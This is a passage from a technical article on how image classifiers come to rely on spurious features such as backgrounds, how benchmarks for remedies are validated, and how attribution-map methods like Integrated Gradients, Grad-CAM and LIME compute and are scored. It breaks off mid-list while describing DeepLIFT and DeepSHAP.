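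The model has no spurious features, yet it produces a large drop and keeps the classifiers' ranking intact, so such a drop is weak evidence that classifiers rely on spurious features. If a spurious feature had stopped predicting the label in the new images, the classifiers that relied on it most should have dropped the most. In the cows and camels example, the classifier that uses the ground scores higher at first, but falls far behind the one that uses the animal when half of each species stands on each type of ground. If the new photographs were just blurrier, both classifiers would probably score lower and could easily keep their order.

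However, the two explanations are hard to separate. If all classifiers rely on the same spurious feature to a similar degree, they will lose accuracy together and keep their ranking. The results for people on CIFAR-10.1 fit this possibility, since whatever made the new images hard for classifiers did not make them hard for people. But Miller and colleagues found that older methods, such as comparing an image with its nearest neighbours in the training set, fell on the same line as neural networks. Such different methods are unlikely to all depend equally on one spurious feature.

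The same paper gives a mathematical result about when to expect such a line. In the simplest setting, images are points in a space with d dimensions, the two classes form round clouds, and the classifiers separate them with a flat boundary. If the new dataset moves the clouds in a random direction, the probits of the old and new accuracies lie almost on a line, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. This happens because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is very unlikely to coincide with the one a classifier uses. Removing the grass from images of cows is not a random change for a classifier that has learned to rely on grass, so the result gives no reason to expect a line in that case.

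### When the line breaks

For some datasets, a classifier's accuracy on familiar kinds of images predicts little about its accuracy on new kinds. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from several hospitals, which stain and scan them differently, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Miller and colleagues found that classifiers with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced this variation considerably, but starting from a network trained on ImageNet didn't make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable.

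This looks more like reliance on spurious features, because equally accurate classifiers evidently learned different things, some of which failed elsewhere. The evidence is still indirect. Many samples from one hospital resemble one another, so the effective number of test images is smaller than it seems, and imitating this with CIFAR-10 made accuracies more variable there too. The linear relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the shifted ones can also weaken for reasons unrelated to backgrounds or stains. Adding a common kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44, while noise with the same statistical structure as the images gave 0.93.

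Classifiers that are more accurate on familiar images can be less accurate on new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the images contain many irrelevant features. A classifier can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which then causes errors on new data. Spurious features can worsen the problem by crowding out the core features.

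Strong evidence for a spurious feature requires a test set in which only that feature changes. The best design shows the same animal on two backgrounds, so that a fall in accuracy cannot be due to the animal's pose or size. It also helps to edit both pictures in the same way, as Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did with ImageNet objects, and to check whether the wrong answers are classes associated with the new background.

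### Large pretrained models

CLIP models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, hundreds of millions in the case of OpenAI's original. They classify an image by comparing it with written class names, so they need no training on the dataset being tested and could avoid learning its peculiarities. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.2, another reproduction of it. Both were only slightly above the line relating ordinary classifiers' accuracy on the two datasets. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to the same pictures without any CIFAR-10 training had smaller drops in accuracy. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, and part from the new images being harder.

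Waterbirds allows a more direct test, because it contains the same birds on land and on water. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water but only 70.1% over land. For landbirds, its accuracy was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. CLIP had never trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned this dependence on backgrounds elsewhere.

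Pasted birds look artificial, so researchers also wanted a test with real photographs. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. One part shows each animal in a typical setting and the other in an unusual one, such as a polar bear on grass. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, reports that CLIP models did notably worse in the unusual settings and that models trained on ImageNet were more robust.

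But the photographs in the two parts show different animals, and two studies from 2025 found that backgrounds explain less of the gap than first appeared. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their surroundings before classifying them. All the CLIP models had gaps of more than 5 points on the original photographs. Two large models had gaps of around 10 and 6 points, which stayed nearly the same without the backgrounds. Something about the animals themselves, such as their pose or size in the picture, must have made the second part harder for those models.

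Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) sorted the errors by cause in *Concept Regions Matter*. One CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with usual backgrounds and 46.6% of those with unusual ones, a gap of 14.5 points. For each error, they used an attribution map of the wrong answer to check whether the high scores lay mainly on the animal or on the background. The scores lay mainly on the background in 6.23% of the errors with usual backgrounds and 7.26% of those with unusual ones. These errors make up about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in the two groups, so they account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 points. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

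This probably understates the role of backgrounds. If a jaguar stands on open grassland, the grass may tip the model towards "cheetah", even though most of the evidence for either cat comes from its coat. The map would then mark the animal, and the error would count as a confusion between similar species. The analysis also depends on the maps being faithful.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the harder of CounterAnimal's two parts consists of settings where CLIP did worse. A dataset built around one kind of model's weaknesses will tend to make other kinds look more robust, which is a further problem with using CounterAnimal to compare CLIP and ImageNet models.

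Agarwal and colleagues made their own benchmark, COVAR, to control the background more tightly. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. The CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for a few. Because the comparison is with unedited photographs, some of the drop may come from flaws that the editing introduced.

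Larger models and broader training data help. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP models separated real examples of a class from misleading ones better than linear classifiers did, and that bigger CLIP models did better still. They had more trouble with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that training on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes made classifiers less dependent on spurious features, but that classes such as "flagpole", which often appears with an American flag, remained strongly affected. Together with the decline that Bersch and colleagues measured in all 35 of their models, these results suggest that scale weakens the dependence on backgrounds but doesn't remove it.

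### Remedies and the datasets used to test them

Researchers have also developed many training methods to make classifiers rely less on spurious features. Group-weighted training, one of the simplest, gives each training image a weight of N / N_g, where N is the number of training images and N_g is the number in the image's group. In the cows and camels example, each cow on grass has a weight of 1,000 / 475, or about 2.1, and each cow on sand a weight of 1,000 / 25, or 40. All four groups then count equally, so a classifier that uses only the ground does no better than guessing on the weighted data. The method requires someone to label the spurious feature in the training images.

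Besides Waterbirds, two datasets are common in tests of such remedies:

- **CelebA** consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is whether the annotators saw the person as a man or a woman.
- **NICO++** has photographs of many kinds of objects, plants and animals. The spurious feature is one of six contexts: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock or water.

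The usual score is worst-group accuracy. If a remedy made classifiers less dependent on spurious features in general, it should rank about equally high on all three datasets.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that methods that work on simple datasets often don't work on richer ones. They used published results for 22 training methods to calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of datasets were correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on data with balanced groups, was the best method on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++.

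This disagreement does not seem to come from either dataset being too easy. If every method scored about 99%, chance would decide their order, but the average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++. The methods were also about equally spread out on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

Chance may still affect results on NICO++, because some of its groups could be very small. In Bell and colleagues' own runs, three methods had worst-group accuracies of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%. These match 15, 16 and 17 correct predictions out of 45, which could come from three runs on a group of 15 images. If the worst group was that small, the methods differed by only one or two correct predictions across the three runs. The best method on Waterbirds also changed, from DFR in the earlier runs to LISA, which trains on blends of images, in the new ones.

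### What a valid benchmark requires

Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements for a benchmark, meaning a dataset together with a score:

1. Ordinary training should fail on it, with clearly different accuracies for different groups. Otherwise there is nothing to remedy.
2. It should separate the methods, by giving them different worst-group accuracies.
3. It should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones. They call this convergent validity.

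The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. The researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and another with group weights, then compared how well each predicts the labels in the worst group of the test set:

K = log [ P(labels | images, weighted network) / P(labels | images, ordinary network) ]

A high K means that the spurious feature is a major reason why the task is hard, since discouraging its use helps a lot. A K near zero means the feature hardly matters. As expected, K rose when the researchers strengthened the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, and fell when they hid the backgrounds under noise. Unlike simpler measures, K accounts for the fact that a network can't exploit a background it doesn't recognise, even one that predicts the label perfectly.

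For each benchmark, they then plotted its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K between the two. If the benchmark is valid, the correlation should fall as the difference grows, and the convergent validity score is the steepness of that fall. The table shows the results for images, and its two spread columns give standard deviations in points.

| Benchmark | Content | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
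|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on land or water | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Birds in town or country | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Faces | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CMNIST | Coloured MNIST digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
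| ImageNetBG | ImageNet-9 photographs | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Photographs from Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |

Bell and colleagues concluded that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements, and that Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI, a benchmark for language models, meet the first two but not the third. They built Animals vs. Plants as a check, using a feature (the continent) that networks can hardly detect, so its low score is reassuring. They treated the other datasets as valid, including CivilComments, a set of online comments. They still said researchers should stop using CelebA, because its labels reinforce harmful views about gender.

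The cutoff is partly a matter of judgement. MetaShift passes and Animals vs. Plants fails, though their spreads across methods are almost identical and their values of K are close. Waterbirds' top score is also partly due to Citybirds, which the researchers made with the same software and group sizes. Results on two such similar datasets will tend to agree, which raises both scores.

NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so group weights made the network's predictions for the worst group worse. Its pictures are hard to classify mainly for reasons other than the spurious feature. NICO++ and Waterbirds differ in how much the spurious feature matters, in the number of classes, and in whether the pictures are real photographs or composites, so their different results don't show that DFR stops working when images become richer.

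The richness of the images also does not decide whether a benchmark is valid. Coloured MNIST digits passed, while ImageNetBG, which is made from ImageNet, failed. LISA was the best method on both the digits and Waterbirds, and CheXpert, with its large medical scans, has almost the same K as Waterbirds. ImageNetBG probably failed because this version has no labels for the backgrounds, so its groups are just the nine classes. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues showed that networks do use the backgrounds in those photographs by swapping them, but the benchmark cannot measure this.

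Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for a new dataset and choosing the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. On five of them, the chosen method matched or beat both the method with the best average over all benchmarks and the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks. The gains were often tiny, such as 87.41% instead of 87.22% on CelebA. On MetaShift, the chosen method did worse, with 72.31% compared with 80.00% for the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks.

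Simple methods that balance the groups were a safer choice. The four tested were weighting the groups, sampling equally from each group, retraining the classifier's final stage, and GroupDRO, which focuses training on whichever group currently has the highest error. All had high worst-group accuracy that varied little between benchmarks. Three of the four need labels for the spurious feature, so someone has to find the feature first.

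## How attribution methods compute a map, and what larger images change

An attribution map can highlight a spurious feature that nobody has labelled, but the meaning of its scores depends on how the method computes them. Every method below starts with a trained network, one image x and one class. Let f(x) be the network's score for that class, usually its logit, and x_i the i-th number in the image. Methods that use gradients give a separate score to each of a pixel's three colour values. Researchers then combine the three scores, for example by adding them and taking the absolute value of the sum.

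### Gradients

The simplest map shows the input gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for ImageNet classifiers:

score_i = |∂f/∂x_i|

One forward pass through the network computes f(x), and one backward pass computes all the derivatives. A high score means the logit would change quickly if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the pixel:

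score_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Suppose a classifier computes the logit f = 4x₁ + x₂, and the pixels have brightness x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. The gradients are 4 and 1, so the logit is more sensitive to x₁. Gradient times input gives 0.4 and 0.9, which are the two pixels' contributions to the logit of 1.3. Deep networks are not linear, so their gradient-times-input scores generally don't add up to the logit.

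Multiplying by the image also makes the map look cleaner. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, point out that the image then acts as a filter independent of the model. The outline of a cow may therefore appear in the map partly because it is in the photograph.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A network can depend heavily on a feature whose gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. Similarly, a classifier's confidence score for a meadow may be so high that making the grass slightly paler has no effect on it.

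Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a reference input x′, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along a straight line between the two:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

In the example, with a reference of 0, the line passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its integral is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

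The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the reference, because the small changes along the line add up to the total change. This property is called completeness, and it means that each score is a share of that difference.

Software approximates the integral with a limited number of steps. If the gradient counts as zero at the bend, the example gives 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking this each time.

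They applied the method to GoogLeNet, using ImageNet photographs. For a cabbage butterfly, some of the high scores were on the leaf it sat on, which could mean the network used the leaf as a cue. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an odd-looking map comes from the model or from the attribution method.

Saturation also occurs in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracked the output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, as a photograph brightened gradually from black. The output for the correct class rose early and then flattened. Much of the total score therefore came from very dark versions of the photograph, which look unlike most training images.

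### Choosing a reference input

Changing the reference changes the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), gives the example f = x₁ × x₂ with both features equal to 1. From a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0.5. From (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Both results are correct because they explain changes from different references.

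Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black reference image for object recognition because it contains no objects and the network's output for it is close to zero. In MNIST the background is already black, so it gets no score and the whole total goes to the strokes of the digit. This means a black reference can't give a score to the gaps on the left side of a 3, even though they help distinguish it from an 8.

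This also happens to objects in photographs. Wherever the image has the same colour as the reference, x_i − x′_i is zero, and so is the score. Integrated Gradients with a black reference did not highlight the black parts of a killer whale, and a reference of any other single colour would give zero to the parts of an object that match it. Gradient times input also gives zero to every black pixel. Many programs rescale photographs so that zero represents the average colour of the dataset, and then gradient times input gives scores near zero to greyish pixels instead.

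This could also hide a spurious feature. If the width of the black border around a medical scan revealed which hospital the scan came from, a classifier could use the border, and the border would still be blank on the map.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives.

| Reference input | Reason to use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The most different image possible | No pixel matches its reference | Still contains a lot of information about the original |
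| A blurred copy | Removes detail without choosing a colour | Gives low scores to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Random noise | Has no single colour | Some pixels match by chance, unless one averages over many references |
| Many training images, averaging the scores | Uses realistic images | Needs more runs of the network for a stable result |

Blurring can understate how much a classifier relies on a smooth background. A clear sky behind an aeroplane looks almost the same after blurring, so it would get a low score even if the classifier relied on it. The researchers found no single reference that was best for all purposes.

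### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs often look like scattered dots. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces this by adding random noise to the image several times and averaging the resulting maps:

score_i = (1/n) × Σ_k ∂f(x + ε_k)/∂x_i

Here n is the number of noisy copies, often 50, and ε_k is the noise in copy k. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the noise's standard deviation is usually 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values.

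The average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose output for an image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of it. Sarpong and Commey note that this is no longer true if the software takes absolute values before averaging. In either case, the score depends on how the network responds to both the photograph and images near it.

The depth of the networks is one likely cause of the noise. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that gradients in plain networks look more like white noise as the networks get deeper, and that residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers, greatly reduce the effect. Classifiers for photographs tend to be deeper than those for digits, so their maps may be noisier even if image size itself has no effect.

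Bansal and colleagues found further evidence that large photographs need not produce noisy gradients. They compared ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with robust versions, trained to withstand small pixel changes designed to mislead them. On the same ImageNet photographs, the robust networks' gradients showed clear structures such as the outline of a goblet. However, the robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet: GoogLeNet scored 50.94%, compared with 68.86% for the ordinary version, and ResNet-50 scored 56.25%, compared with 75.59%.

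*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the dots reflect real features of the network or a limitation of the method. Carter and colleagues showed that networks can classify CIFAR-10 images from a few scattered pixels, so a map of scattered dots could be faithful.

Smoothing may then remove real differences between networks. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies, the SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of the robust one. Someone comparing these maps might conclude that the networks use the same features.

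Integrated Gradients can be noisy too. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, 2021) attributes part of the noise to the method's straight-line path, which changes all pixels at the same rate. In an image of a flower pot, a path that changes the least important pixels first left less noise outside the pot. But this is only an improvement if the network was not using the background.

### Changing the backward pass

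Most of these networks contain ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a. In the ordinary backward pass, a derivative g arriving at such a unit continues only if a was positive. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also requires g to be positive:

value passed back = g if a > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

For example, if a = 3 and g = −2, ordinary backpropagation passes back −2, while Guided Backpropagation passes back 0. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes Guided Backpropagation as a combination of ordinary backpropagation and Deconvnet, an older method that checks only the sign of g.

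Guided Backpropagation produces sharp maps, but it discards negative values at every layer, so the final score is no longer the derivative of the logit and has no simple interpretation. The maps may also look much the same after researchers replace the network's weights with random ones.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. Its basic rule is

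R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj] × R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j, x_i is the value of unit i in the layer below, and w_ij is the weight between them. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the score of a pixel is its share of the logit.

This rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1 and the two inputs receive 60 and −58. A common remedy is to add a small number ε to the denominator. Other versions of LRP use different rules for different layers.

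LRP's basic rule assigns no relevance to a black pixel with the value 0, because x_i w_ij is 0. In a ReLU network without constant terms, LRP with the ε rule gives essentially the same map as gradient times input.

How a network is built can also affect its LRP scores. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks, one that subtracts 1 from an input before a ReLU unit and one that subtracts it after. The two networks have the same output for every input, but LRP gives them different scores. Integrated Gradients gives both the same scores, because it depends only on the function a network computes.

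### Grad-CAM's coarse grid

Convolutional networks process images through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of grids called channels. A channel has high values where the network detects a particular pattern. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the channels of the last convolutional layer, as follows:

1. Compute the derivative of the logit with respect to every cell of every channel.
2. Average the derivatives over the Z cells of channel k to get its weight, w_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂f/∂A^k_ij, where A^k_ij is the value of the channel in cell (i, j).
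3. Compute the score of each cell, max(0, Σ_k w_k A^k_ij), and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

A high score means that patterns favouring the class are strongly present in that part of the grid. The scores don't add up to the logit, and setting negative values to zero removes any evidence against the class. Averaging the derivatives can also put high scores in the wrong places, so a later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies derivatives and channel values cell by cell.

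For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. The smaller ResNets used for CIFAR-10 typically end with an 8 by 8 grid, so their maps are about as coarse relative to the size of the picture. But a large photograph can contain details that are much smaller relative to the whole picture. A watermark of 20 by 20 pixels would fill about 40% of one cell, and the map could not separate it from the wall or sky around it. Each cell also receives information from an area much larger than its own square, so the cue may lie outside that square.

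### Removing parts of the image

Another approach is to hide part of the image and run the network again. Occlusion does this with a patch p:

score_p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Occlusion scores each region of an image by how much the network's output drops when that region is hidden. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes how Zeiler and Fergus did this by moving a grey patch across the image. Occlusion doesn't need access to the inside of the network, but it does require choosing a colour for the patch, which is much like choosing a reference input.

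Hiding one pixel of a photograph usually has little effect, because its neighbours have almost the same colour. A single pixel can matter more in a small digit, where a stroke is only a few pixels wide. A larger patch hides more of these similar pixels, but no single size suits every photograph. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on a black image of 224 by 224 pixels and tried patches between 5 and 53 pixels wide. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps, because enough of the ball always remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the maps made with large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. MNIST largely avoids this problem because its makers scaled the digits to a similar size.

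Occlusion can also miss information that is repeated in places far apart. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by grass, and an image has grass on both sides of the cow. If the grass on either side is enough for an output of 1, hiding one side leaves the output at 1, so both sides get a score of 0.

LIME addresses this by hiding several regions at once:

1. Divide the image into d regions of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
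2. Make many copies with random regions hidden, and run the network on each.
3. Record each copy as a list z, where z_j is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden.
4. Fit a linear formula g(z) = φ₀ + Σ_j φ_j z_j to the network's outputs by minimising Σ_z π(z) × [f(x_z) − g(z)]², where x_z is the copy and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The score φ_j estimates how much the output rises when region j is visible. LIME usually adds a penalty that keeps the formula simple, for instance by limiting it to a few regions.

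KernelSHAP fits the same kind of formula without the penalty, and requires the scores to add up to the difference between the full image and one with every region hidden. It weights a copy with m visible regions by

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)]

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m regions out of d. If it could use every possible copy, the scores would be Shapley values, which come from game theory. To calculate a Shapley value directly, one reveals the regions one at a time, records how much the output changes when region j appears, and averages this over all possible orders. In the example with the grass, whichever side appears first raises the output from 0 to 1, so each side gets 0.5.

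The amount of computation these methods need depends strongly on the number of parts. The table shows roughly how many times each method must run the network if it treats every pixel as a separate part.

| Method | MNIST digit | Photograph, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Guided Backpropagation, LRP, Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 | 20–300 |
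| Occlusion of single pixels | 784 | 50,176 |
| Shapley values, one order | 784 | 50,176 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ |

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute even for MNIST. Sampling is more practical, but a 224×224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, and without further assumptions, fitting a linear formula with one score per value takes at least 150,528 altered copies of the image. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore group the values into regions, often a few dozen, and give each region one score. A small watermark then shares its score with everything else in its region.

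### How settings change the map

Bansal and colleagues tested how much these settings affect the maps. They applied seven attribution methods to 1,735 ImageNet photographs that the ordinary and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 all classified correctly, then changed one setting at a time and compared the maps.

For a photograph of a matchstick, LIME gave a different map each time the random seed, the number that determines which regions it hides, was changed. Across the dataset, occlusion maps varied even more with the patch size than SmoothGrad maps did with the number of noisy copies. Changing the patch width by one pixel left the maps nearly identical, but a score for how well they located the object still varied by about 10% of its average.

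The number of superpixels seemed to affect LIME far more than the random seed did. The researchers measured this with insertion scores, which show how quickly the class probability rises as the highest-scoring pixels are added to an empty image. The scores varied 130.5 times as much with the number of superpixels as with the seed. However, this ratio compares averages over all 1,735 photographs, and random differences between seeds largely cancel out in those averages, so it exaggerates how much more the number of superpixels matters for any one map.

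Maps for the robust networks were often more stable. Their quality scores varied 2.4 times less on average, although LIME and occlusion maps did not consistently benefit. Robust training makes a network less sensitive to changes in individual pixels, which doesn't necessarily help when LIME or occlusion removes a whole region.

All these photographs came from ImageNet, so the study doesn't show whether maps of simple images would be more stable. Some settings, such as the patch size, would matter less on MNIST, but the random seed could affect LIME on any dataset.

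### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. CLIP ViT-L/14, for example, divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches. At each layer, attention weights determine how much information each patch receives from the others.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP work on these networks without changes. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the convolutional channels, and LRP needs additional rules for attention, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image.

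It may seem simpler to display the attention weights themselves. But Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so the weights alone don't establish what the prediction depends on. They describe two methods that go further. Attention rollout combines the attention matrices A⁽¹⁾ to A⁽ᴸ⁾ of all L layers by multiplying them:

rollout = Π_l (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I) / 2

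The identity matrix I represents the shortcut that lets each patch keep its own information. The formula contains no class score, so the map is the same for "cow" and "camel". Transformer relevance propagation avoids this because it starts with the score of a chosen class and, like LRP, passes it back through the attention and the other layers.

Some recent methods ignore the network's internal structure and search for the most important regions. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, divide each photograph into 50 superpixels and rate a set of regions S by

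G(S) = p(only S visible) + 1 − p(S hidden)

where p is the probability of the class. A set gets a high rating if it is enough for the prediction by itself and the prediction fails without it. An ordinary greedy search adds the best region, rates all the remaining ones again, and continues until it has ranked them all. PhaseWin rates all the remaining regions only at the start of each phase, then rechecks just the most promising ones before starting the next phase. The resulting map shows an order of importance, with no claim about how much each region contributed.

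On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, the greedy search had an average insertion score of 0.824 and needed 1,736 runs of the network per image. PhaseWin reached 0.799 with 872 runs. RISE, which averages the network's outputs over random masks, scored 0.636 with 5,000 runs, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.421.

This comparison favours the search methods, because they choose regions by almost the same quantity that the insertion score measures. Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, which measures how well the scores of randomly chosen parts of an image match the drop in output when those parts are removed. Plain gradients (0.188) and Integrated Gradients (0.189) did slightly better on this measure than the greedy search (0.174) and PhaseWin (0.172).

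Gradients also did not do clearly worse on the transformer than on convolutional networks. Their insertion score was 0.440 on CLIP ViT-L/14, 0.350 on a convolutional version of CLIP and 0.465 on an ordinary ResNet-101. The comparison is rough because the scores depend partly on how confident each network is.

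## Scoring attribution maps by removing pixels, from MNIST to ImageNet

Attribution methods often give different maps for the same prediction. Researchers rarely have a correct map to compare them with, so they usually test the maps indirectly, by removing pixels. If a map is faithful, masking its highest-scoring pixels should change the network's output more than masking other pixels.

### Deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n

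Deletion masks the pixels one after another, starting with the highest-scoring one, and averages the network's output over all the steps:

Deletion = (1/L) × Σ_k f(x with the k highest-scoring pixels masked)

Here k runs from 1 to L, the largest number of pixels masked. A low value is better, because the output should fall quickly.

Suppose an image has four pixels, a, b, c and d, all with the value 1, and a network computes f = 3a + b. The network outputs 4 for the full image, and masking a pixel sets its value to 0.

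| Order of removal | Output after each step | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (correct) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| d, c, b, a (reversed) | 4, 4, 3, 0 | 2.75 |

A random order would score 1.5 on average. Insertion instead starts with a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high value is better. In the example, the correct order gives outputs of 3, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.75, and the reversed order averages 1.25.

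Deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the pixels. Sensitivity-n also tests the size of the scores. It masks many random sets S of n pixels and calculates the correlation r between each set's total score and the drop in output:

Sensitivity-n = r( Σ_{i∈S} score_i , f(x) − f(x with S masked) )

In the example, the scores 3, 1, 0 and 0 match the drops exactly, so the correlation is 1. The scores 4, 3, 2 and 1 rank the pixels in the same order and have the same deletion score, but with n = 2 their correlation is only 0.91.

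Deletion and insertion scores also depend on how confident the network is. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet networks. On images they classified correctly, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and an adversarially robust one had 0.56. The ordinary networks consistently scored better on insertion, and the robust ones on deletion. This would be expected even if the maps were equally good, because if one network's probabilities are half as high as another's at every step, both of its scores are also half as high, which counts as better on deletion and worse on insertion. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods on one network than for comparing networks.

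### Fourteen methods on eight datasets

*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), is the broadest comparison of simple and richer datasets. They applied 14 attribution methods to 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. They rated the resulting maps with deletion, insertion, Sensitivity-n and several related scores, and compared them with maps of random numbers.

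| Datasets | Image size | Network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 | Small network with two convolutional layers |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 32 × 32 × 3 | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | 224 × 224 × 3 | ResNet18 |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, most methods did significantly better than random maps on nearly every score. A new method tested only on these datasets would probably score well, but so would most other methods.

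On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the three datasets of large photographs, the methods split into two families, each of which did better on some scores and worse on others. One consisted of Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP. The other consisted of three methods that compare the image with reference inputs:

- **DeepLIFT** compares the value of each unit in the network with its value for a reference input, and passes the differences back to the pixels.
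- **DeepSHAP** averages DeepLIFT's scores over several reference images to approximate Shapley values.
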